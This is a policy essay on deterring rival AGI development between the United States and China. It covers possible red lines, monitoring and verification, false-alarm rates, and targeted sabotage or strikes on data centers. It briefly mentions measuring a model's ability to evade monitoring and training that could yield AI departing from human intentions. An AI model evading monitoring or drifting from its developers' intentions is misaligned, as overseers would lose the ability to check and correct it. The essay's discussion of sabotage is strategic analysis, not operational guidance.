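*Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, brought the subject into the news in August 2026. Stokes considers the case in which China leads, so the United States would be the state making the threat. Two of his nine recommendations concern this case. He advises the US government to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI and better ways to track how close each country is to AGI.

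Stokes does not recommend attacking China, but he discusses attacks as an option. A state that has fallen behind might sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considers military strikes on the data centers used to train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system exists. He notes that bombing would cross a threshold that neither country has crossed with the other, and that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

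At an online event in early September, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This goes further than an exercise because it concerns the evidence for a real decision, but it is still a call to prepare.

The headlines dropped most of these distinctions. Wilkins (2026) told readers of the website Futurism, in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, that a security adviser's "brilliant idea" was to bomb Chinese data centers to smithereens. Eight days after the report was published, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed the story in its AI incident monitor, which uses machine-written summaries, as *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). CNAS's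 own newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), introduced the report as a study of how the competition could play out and of the choices and risks facing both sides.

Some of the criticism applies to the report as well as the headlines. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers because of how someone might use them in the future would be the height of recklessness. That objection applies to any preventive attack, however carefully the government has rehearsed it.

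The exercise CNAS proposed is not strictly a deterrent threat, because a government can run it in secret and a plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. "Developing AGI" also doesn't define a clear forbidden act, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat tied to such a vague term would do little to shape a rival's expectations. The coverage may have influenced perceptions more than the text did. A Chinese official who saw only the headlines could conclude that Washington was considering a bombing campaign, when a think tank had suggested an exercise.

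### Iran's attacks on data centers

Iran has threatened and attacked data centers, though not to stop anyone from leading in AI. In March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against it. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes the strikes as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of further targets that included dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

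According to The Washington Times (2026), the Guard also threatened to hit Stargate, a large AI data center in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. The threat had a specific target and a clear red line, but it was meant to deter bombing, not AI development. The case supports one part of the argument for MAIM, that a much weaker state can reach data centers with ordinary weapons. It provides no evidence that a state would attack them in peacetime because it feared the AI that might be developed there. The targets were also in small Gulf states, not on a nuclear power's territory.

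News accounts of Trump and Xi Jinping's three meetings in 2026 mention no threat by either man to sabotage the other country's AI projects. A government could make such a threat privately, and espionage or covert sabotage would not appear in a communiqué. In public, the two countries have dealt with each other's AI programmes through chip controls, statements of intent and, since May 2026, talks.

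### Chip controls as pressure

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The thinking behind American policy in this period resembles the premise of MAIM. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread among officials after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, along with the belief that AGI would come soon and suddenly. Applied to China, these ideas became a strategy of doing everything possible to stop it from reaching AGI first.

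The US has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a second-tier AI chip, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, according to CNAS. Around the time of his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Washington cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but deliveries stalled. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department imposed new restrictions, which also cover data centers outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 remains the most advanced chip China may buy. He said there had been few orders because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

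These measures put pressure on China's AI projects, but they are only partly coercion. To coerce a rival, a state must make clear what the rival can do to avoid harm. The chip controls mostly just impose the harm, since Washington has not said what China could stop doing in return for unrestricted sales. Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, which takes or blocks something without needing the other side's consent, and a ban on chip sales is closer to brute force by peaceful means. The ban could become coercive if the United States offered to lift it in return for a specified restraint, or threatened to tighten it if China took a specified step. The threat would have to involve restrictions not yet imposed, because a penalty already in force gives China no reason to comply.

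The controls also give mixed evidence about willingness. Two successive administrations have accepted lost sales and diplomatic friction for four years to slow a rival's AI, which shows that the concern is serious. But the government has also allowed sales of good AI chips to China for a share of the revenue, which it would be unlikely to do if it were convinced that a Chinese lead would mean subjugation.

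China has responded by reducing its dependence. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing's declining urgency about getting relief. Asia Times (2026) found broad agreement among Chinese state media and commentators that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, each use of chip controls will make them less effective the next time.

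### What the three governments say about dominance

American leaders state the ambition that MAIM is supposed to deter. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were already using. Neither statement announces an intelligence recursion, and politicians often use "dominance" to mean market share, but a rival looking for signs of intent would still find many.

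China's official position is that no one should seek dominance. In a position paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations conference in December 2021, it urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objected to technological monopolies and to unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to chip controls. Both documents predate MAIM, but the second suggests how Beijing would react to a threat against its own projects. In Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called on China and the United States to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump said at the same gathering that he opposed global regulation.

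These positions fit each country's place in the race. The leader rejects rules that might slow it, while China, which is behind, favours rules that would restrain the leader. The Chinese statements may still be sincere, but they would be stronger evidence if China were ahead.

Russian president Vladimir Putin expressed the fear behind MAIM years before it was proposed. In September 2017 he told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly on it. In November 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about Russia because it has a huge nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry. They doubt that American promises of peaceful use would reassure Moscow, and suggest that a country in its position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals'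 projects or stealing their models. The Kremlin has not announced such a policy.

### The US–China channel on AI

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing about AI safety began in May 2024 and then stopped for two years, though in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI safety came up again when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On the flight home, he said they had discussed "standard guardrails", but the two sides signed nothing, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Bessent described the plan as a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue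 on AI* (2026) reports. Guo said the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together to promote the technology's development and improve its governance.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

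On November 10 Bessent described a broader dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI in general. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says its purpose is to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting he reported that the two countries had also agreed not to launch a major military operation on an AI system's decision without human involvement. This agreement limits how a state may use AI in war but not what AI it may build, so a government with a large lead could comply and still overpower its rivals.

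The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip controls and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) nonetheless describes the meeting as warm. The two presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

The channel matters for deterrence chiefly because a government could use it to explain what it fears and ask what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja expected the threat of sabotage to push states into this kind of contact. The governments say the channel grew out of concern about non-state actors, accidents and misunderstandings, which suggests that states can start talking without such a threat. But what they have agreed so far is much weaker than the inspections Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind.

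Even the alert system is unfinished. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might want to use the channel to ask whether the other side caused an unexplained failure in a training run. It would have no evident duty to report a decision to automate all its AI research.

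## Which act would trigger the threat, and how it would be detected

A government that cannot rely on its rival's reports has to monitor the rival itself, and must first decide what to look for. The debate covers five possible red lines: fully automated AI research, dangerous capabilities shown in tests, the size of training runs, the concentration of compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems), and the production of advanced chips. A red line at automated research would cover little harmless activity, but outsiders could barely detect that research and would have little time left once a rival crossed the line. A red line at chip production would give years of warning, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary business.

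### Five possible red lines

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. According to Abecassis's essay for MIRI, Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be discernible from outside. But little would change outside on the day it began, because a data center running AI researchers draws power and gives off heat much like one that serves paying customers. The evidence is inside the company, in who chooses the experiments and how much of the compute goes to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports some of these facts about the company, including the share of its AI research that AI performs, on the grounds that the world cannot see inside the laboratories today, but a rival government would have to take the figures on trust.

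The word "fully" also makes this line easy to evade. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the research and works 100 times as fast as people, the research runs about nine times as fast as before. A laboratory could stop there, keep a few people to approve results, and truthfully deny that it had begun a recursion.

Using capabilities shown in tests as the trigger would give somewhat earlier warning, because a company that has a dangerous model must still put it to use. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. Anyone can test a model that a company sells or offers for download, but a rival would worry most about unreleased models. This trigger would also cover much useful work, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help repair them, and one with expertise in virology could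 help develop vaccines.

Training runs are easier to define, because the amount of computation in a run is roughly

*N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *N* chips, each capable of *s* operations per second, work at a fraction *u* of full speed for *t* seconds. To take invented numbers, 100,000 chips that each manage 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider might estimate *N* from the size of a building and its power supply, but would have to guess *u* and *t*, and could not tell whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore imagines an agreement under which both countries declare every run above a set size in advance and keep tamper-evident records of what their chips do. A declaration would give warning weeks or months before the model was finished.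 It would also cover large models with purely commercial uses.

A limit on computation misses progress that comes from better methods, so a threshold that catches the right projects this year may miss them next year. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with its R1 model, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. At about the same time, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that capability comes from ever larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that use more computation to reason about each question.

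Concentrated compute is much easier to see. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centers for leading models are so large and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. A rival could notice a data center while it was being built, but would learn little about its purpose from the building. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling high-end chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and set sabotage plans in motion, when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

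Chip production gives the longest warning, because a factory takes years to build and equip, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. But those chips also go into phones, scientific computers and every commercial AI service.

Abecassis favours these two early lines. He argues that deterrence should forestall advanced AI development altogether, by acting on chip fabrication or the concentration of compute, because a state can monitor and block those in practice. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. His case against the late lines is persuasive, but he does not work out how much compute would be too much or how a rival would count it. The United States already has enormous data centers, so enforcing an early line that required it to give them up would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence. Enforcing a line somewhat above the largest existing cluster would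 still be deterrence, but the leader could do a great deal without crossing it.

### Small steps and short intervals

A rival can approach any of these lines gradually. Abecassis compares the problem to "salami slicing" in Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. Each new model helps AI researchers a little more than the last, and no government is likely to risk a war because automation has risen by a few percentage points. A numerical limit on training runs would give a definite point at which to object, though a company could keep each run just below it.

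Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make automated research possible, does not remove the difficulty. A company that trains a model to be a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at AI research, intentionally or not. Developers also cannot reliably predict their own results, such as how good the next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can improve considerably after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks, so it could pass an inspection in March and be over the line by June without any new large training run.

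The interval between crossing the line and gaining dominance also has to be long enough for the threatening state to notice the violation, confirm it, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage. Suppose a recursion needs six months to produce a decisive advantage. If intelligence officers need two months to notice it and one to confirm it, and leaders take another month to decide, two months remain for sabotage. If the recursion needs only six weeks, it finishes before the officers notice it. Abecassis thinks a line at automated research would require a speed and accuracy that seem practically unattainable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider long enough. They add that if it proves too short, the inspections they recommend could support earlier lines that leave more time to respond.

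The answer depends on those projections, which are forecasts of something that has never happened. The threatening state also needs to be confident about how long the interval will last before it can safely wait for better evidence. Stokes, in a report for CNAS, raises the possibility that the emergence of AGI will be neither discrete nor observable. He advises the United States to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, which is sensible if neither is reliable alone.

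### The dispute over perplexity

Choosing a measurable limit is hard even for companies that want one and have full access to their own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in late 2026. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of a measure called perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards.

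Perplexity comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, its average loss over *n* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *pₙ*)

Perplexity is the exponential of *L*, so a lower figure means better prediction. With natural logarithms, an *L* of 0.7 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach values of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know which ones. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.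 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for such agreed limits on November 30, with safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computation. A laboratory that finds a more efficient way to pretrain gets a better model from the same chips, and perplexity would register that improvement even though a count of operations would miss it. An employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, made this point in reactions that the blogger thezvi collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

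The blogger Davidmanheim (2026) made the first complaint in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noting that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.77 and 0.59, so a rule against going below 0.7 would stop only the second model. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the figures were easy to adjust and that they had not made a specific proposal. The problem is probably solvable, but two hostile governments would also have to agree on the adjustment.

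The more serious objection is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves at tasks by receiving rewards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of December 4, included the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as a limit. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A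 government watching only perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

The other two drawbacks Kaplan identifies concern how companies would respond. A developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss figure looks worse but the model is just as capable. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's point that laboratories held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman concluded that a limit must also cover AI research, since better algorithms would otherwise keep accumulating until someone used or stole them.

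Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would measure the danger better than perplexity does, but only someone with access to the laboratory can measure them, and the speedup of AI research is close to the red line Hendrycks started with. A state under threat of sabotage would also have a stronger motive to manipulate the figures than a company that has voluntarily accepted a limit.

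### What a rival government can find out

Satellites are the most dependable source. They show where a data center is, how large it is and how much power equipment surrounds it, and AI makes the images quicker to search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Chinese firm MizarVision claims to have located American weapons across the Middle East before the 2026 war with Iran and to have exposed the refuelling patterns of US carrier groups. The firm is promoting itself with these claims, but a data center is easier to find than a carrier because it never moves. Satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing, and images of a known site do not help detect computing spread over many smaller ones.

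Espionage can reveal what happens inside AI companies, and Arnold thinks China has the easier task. Security is poor even at the largest American companies, while Chinese firms have close ties to a state that monitors its citizens with few restrictions. The United States benefits from Chinese companies' practice of publishing models, but published models don't show what a company has kept back. A threatened state would also have good reason to deceive, and Arnold expects it to understate its progress, perhaps with propaganda that AI helps to design. Even truthful informants may mislead. Developers often misjudge their own models, so a researcher's opinion that the next one will change everything is weak evidence.

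Spying on a laboratory is also dangerous because an agent who can observe a rival's progress can often steal its methods too. The victim therefore cannot tell whether the spy wants to check its progress or copy its work. Arnold notes that the Cold War powers tacitly tolerated some spying, but that some botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

Tracking the chips would narrow the uncertainty. Hendrycks and Khoja propose hardware that lets others verify a chip's location. Daley goes further and describes chips that use cryptography to attest to the work they have done without disclosing secret details of the training. Hendrycks and Khoja called the research on such measures early but promising in September 2025, and in August 2026 Daley was still discussing them as parts of an agreement that does not exist. The system would not cover chips without these features, including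 any that China makes for itself.

Inspectors could settle many of the remaining questions if the other side let them in, but Washington and Beijing have not agreed to any inspections of AI projects. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, which is a useful trial of the method, but nobody has suggested that those evaluators report to China. Daley recalls how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than the results of technical calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the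 only kind that required inspectors.

AI might eventually inspect sites and report only whether they comply. *Superintelligence Strategy* reserves AI-assisted verification for a far future in which AI development is less centralised and needs less computing power. Arnold objects that the tools do not yet exist and may arrive after the dangerous threshold has passed. Daley argues that even if the tools work well, the better analysis that detects more violations also lets the inspecting side infer more secrets from the same records, which gives the inspected side a reason to release less. He draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Daley adds that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring at all.

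Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will give the rival a reason to accept inspections, but Abecassis finds this plan circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. If it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed the line, the rival has little reason to fear the threat and admit inspectors. The one solution Abecassis sees is to threaten targets the state can already find, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival agrees to transparency. He notes that this is apparently unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail, and he thinks any information obtained this way would need close scrutiny.

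A state that needs inspections to make its threat credible may be unable to get them without a credible threat. This problem is worst when the trigger is automated research, which outsiders can hardly see, and less severe when it is large data centers. A state could begin with a crude threat against clusters above a certain size and offer to exempt any that the rival opens to inspection. But this threat would cover a lot of legitimate business, and the state would have to make it believable before it had any of the inspections it was asking for.

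### False alarms

Even good detection produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 5% of rival projects commit a violation in a given year, and detection catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, it would catch 40 of the 50 violators and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, would be true. A government that watched ten projects would get about one false alarm a year and one true alarm every two and a half years.

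Catching more violations would barely make alarms more reliable, since even perfect detection raises the share of true alarms only to 34%. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 10% to 1% raises it to 81%. A state could also wait for a second source with the same error rates to confirm an alarm. If the two sources are independent, 77% of the alarms they both raise are true, but the state misses 36% of violations instead of 20% and loses time.

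Whether to act on a doubtful alarm depends on the stakes. Let *P* be the chance that the alarm is true, *M* the harm of ignoring a real violation and *F* the harm of attacking an innocent project. If sabotage would work, acting is the better choice when

*PM* > (1 − *P*)*F*

With *P* at about 30%, that holds once *M* is more than about 2.4 times *F*. A government that thinks a missed violation means permanent subjugation would easily exceed that ratio, so it might attack even while believing the alarm was probably false. Arnold fears this, and describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. A government that has publicly promised to respond to violations may also find it harder to ignore an alarm.

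The American military came close to acting on a false alarm about China in the spring of 2026, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

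Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats it as something that could have ended in human extinction. Boarding one ship is a long way from extinction, and CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, but the way the error arose is worrying even without that risk. The chatbot had drawn on two kinds of source, which would normally make a finding more reliable, but a single error in combining them spoiled the result. The calculation for double alarms assumes no such error.

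A false report about an AI project would be harder to catch than one about a ship's cargo. Someone can inspect the cargo or check it against other records, but the purpose of a training run may be unclear even to many of the people working on it. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies share no single standard for verifying information that AI produces.

### Ambiguous lines and mild responses

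Hendrycks and Khoja deny that a threat needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also restrain people with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", and Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which tries to be exact, especially fragile. A vague line also helps against salami slicing, because a rival cannot safely stop just short of a line it cannot locate. Hendrycks and Khoja still want a state to start from something as definite as a recursion and clarify through regular talks how it would respond to particular developments.

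The analogies are weaker than they look. A blackout is sudden and everyone recognises it as harm, and a rival that wants to avoid causing one knows what not to do. Automating research is gradual, and companies regard it as normal business. The grid may also have survived partly because rivals never wanted to attack it. Courts have given "reasonable" a workable meaning over many cases, but no court would settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing over what counts as a recursion.

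If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would use early, mild sabotage as a warning. This idea has some support because an intrusion that briefly slows a training run does much less harm than a missile if the suspicion is wrong, so a state can justify it on weaker evidence. A rival that understands the warning can then explain itself or stop before the state responds again.

But mild responses are also tempting to use often, and mistakes add up. At the error rates above, and assuming errors are independent from year to year, a project that never crosses the line has a 65% chance of causing at least one false alarm within ten years. If every alarm leads to some sabotage, the project's government may decide that it gains very little by staying behind the line.

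## What makes the threat targeted

A false alarm does less damage if the response falls on one project than if it falls on a country's whole AI industry. That is a good reason to prefer a targeted threat, which names one act and singles out the project or people behind it. A state that makes such a threat has four things to choose:

- the act that would trigger it
- the assets it would hit
- the people whose decision it is meant to change
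- how far its effects may spread.

A threat can have a narrow trigger but a broad response. China could threaten to black out a city in response to a single act, such as fully automated research at one American company.

### Narrow threats and general ones

American strategists have long disagreed about whether the same threat can deter everyone. Ford (2026), in *Conceptual Challenges of “Tailoring” Nuclear Deterrence*, describes the dispute using the nuclear strategist Keith Payne's terms. "Easy deterrence" thinkers, among whom Payne counts Schelling, hold that any sensible leader will fear nuclear destruction in much the same way. "Difficult deterrence" thinkers argue that leaders differ in their values, beliefs and appetite for risk, so a threat has to suit the opponent. This approach became known as tailored deterrence, a term Ford traces to a briefing Payne gave to US Strategic Command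 in 1993. The Pentagon adopted it in 2006. Payne (2026) still relies on a warning from the scholars Gordon Craig and Alexander George that nothing can replace knowledge of how an adversary thinks.

A threat tailored to what a rival's leaders value is not always narrow. If they would care little about losing a laboratory but dread losing their export markets, a tailored threat would aim at the exports, and so would not be targeted in the sense used here.

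A narrow threat can be easier to believe because the threatening state loses less by carrying it out. Suppose a state would lose 200 units of value if all its data centers were destroyed, but it sees only a 5% chance that its rival would dare to attack them. Its expected loss is 10. Losing one training cluster might mean a loss of only 30, but if the state thinks that response is 80% likely, its expected loss is 24. A narrow threat also leaves the threatening state with harsher responses it can use to deter a second violation.

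A narrow threat is also easier to understand. Schelling noted that a deterrent threat is usually inherently connected to what it is about, as when a garrison's position shows which ground it will defend. Sabotage of an automated research project would show that the project was the grievance, whereas sanctions could be a response to many things. The threatening state still has to say which act is forbidden. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), from the Dutch research centre HCSS, lists failure to define the behaviour to be deterred as the first of seven common errors in assessing deterrence. Lonergan finds some support for specific threats in cyber conflict, where great powers have struggled to deter malicious capabilities in general but have had more success with particular attacks. Her comparison supports threats to deter uses of AI more than threats to deter research.

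A targeted threat is also easier to comply with, because a government that gives up only fully automated research can keep its chatbots, its cloud industry and most of its military software. If it had to give up advanced AI altogether, it would lose nearly everything the technology offers and might prefer to risk the threat being carried out.

The drawback of the narrow threat is that it is weaker. A weight of 24 will not restrain a government that values lasting dominance at 1,000, and such a government may accept the loss of a cluster and carry on. Ford also identifies three practical limits on tailoring: nobody knows an adversary well enough, adversaries change, and one arsenal has to serve against several of them. He therefore recommends some deliberate bluntness, so that the posture works tolerably well even if some assumptions about the adversary are wrong. He is writing about nuclear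 forces, which take decades to build, but AI projects change much faster than governments do. Sabotage prepared for one company's software may be useless after the company moves to new chips, so a state that wants a dependable threat may have to prepare cruder options that do more harm to bystanders.

### Whether a project can be hit alone

Frontier training, ordinary commercial services and military work can share the same data centers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon's main cloud networks run on the commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. News organisations have said that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, the same model that answers ordinary customers' questions, during the war with Iran.

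The method of sabotage mainly determines how much else is damaged. An intrusion confined to one project's software can leave neighboring servers working. A cooling failure stops everything that depends on the same equipment, and an attack on a power plant may also cut power to homes and hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues order their escalation ladder by severity, which is a poor guide to how far the effects would spread. They place a cyberattack on a nearby power plant below a missile strike on a data center, but if the data center is isolated and the plant supplies a city, the cyberattack could hurt many more people.

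The growth of private power supplies may make threats against data centers easier to target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that American developers are quickly building power plants dedicated to individual data centers. A saboteur could disable one of these with less risk to the public grid.

After Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, several banks, two payments platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages, according to Tech Policy Press. Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping copies of a service in separate zones, but several zones failed at once. This is a serious problem for targeted sabotage. If a frontier project can move to another site, the attacker may have to hit several sites together, which would also disable the backups that other customers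 rely on.

### Proposals to separate dangerous projects

Suppose a frontier project uses 20% of a data center's capacity and an attack destroys the building. The attack eliminates four units of other work for every unit of the project's work. If the project used 95% of the capacity, the attack would eliminate only one unit of other work for every nineteen units of the project's. Several proposals aim for something like the second case.

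The remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, on the model of Cold War missile silos, would keep attacks away from cities but would not protect the customers, who may be on another continent. Companies would also have to train their models in one place, such as a desert, and serve customers from another. This might be practical because, according to Brookings, services that answer users in real time benefit from being close to them, while training runs depend much less on location.

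However, a rule that covered only training would leave a large gap, because automated AI research would consist largely of running existing models to help develop new ones. Brookings counts this inference for research as part of frontier development. The remote sites would have to house it too, and companies would lose some freedom to move chips between research and serving customers as demand changes.

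Governments could then declare which facilities do frontier work and let inspectors confirm that the others do not. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed flights helped countries show that they were not hiding missile deployments. But a declaration would also give the rival a list of targets, so the declaring government would need some confidence that the rival meant to leave compliant sites alone. A government that planned to cheat would prefer to hide its project among the servers of banks and hospitals, where an attack would do the most harm to others.

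Limits agreed in advance would let a state respond to a specific excess. If a declared site were allowed to run only a certain amount of automated research, the other side could demand an end to only the surplus. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let states halt a project together, but do not explain how these would work. A reliable switch would be more selective than any attack because it would not have to damage anything. However, the threatened state would have to install it, so the switch would be more a part of a treaty than a weapon.

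### Companies, host countries, suppliers and researchers

An asset's owner, the country where it is located and the government that controls its use may all be different. Schelling recounts that in the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy addressed his demands to the Soviet Union, although the missiles were in Cuba, and said he hoped no harm would come to the Cubans. The Soviet government tried to present the crisis as a dispute between the United States and Cuba. A state that threatens an AI project must also decide which of these parties to address.

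China could aim a threat at Washington or at the company that runs the project. Companies make strategic choices of their own, and a government may depend on a company it cannot fully control. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to its cloud in October 2025, and that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

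Commercial pressure on one company, such as exclusion from a market, carries little risk of war and mainly affects the company's owners, staff and customers. But its competitors could continue the same research. A threat addressed to the government covers all the companies, provided the government can restrain them. Physical sabotage of a company's site in the United States would be an attack on American territory whether the threat was addressed to the company or the government.

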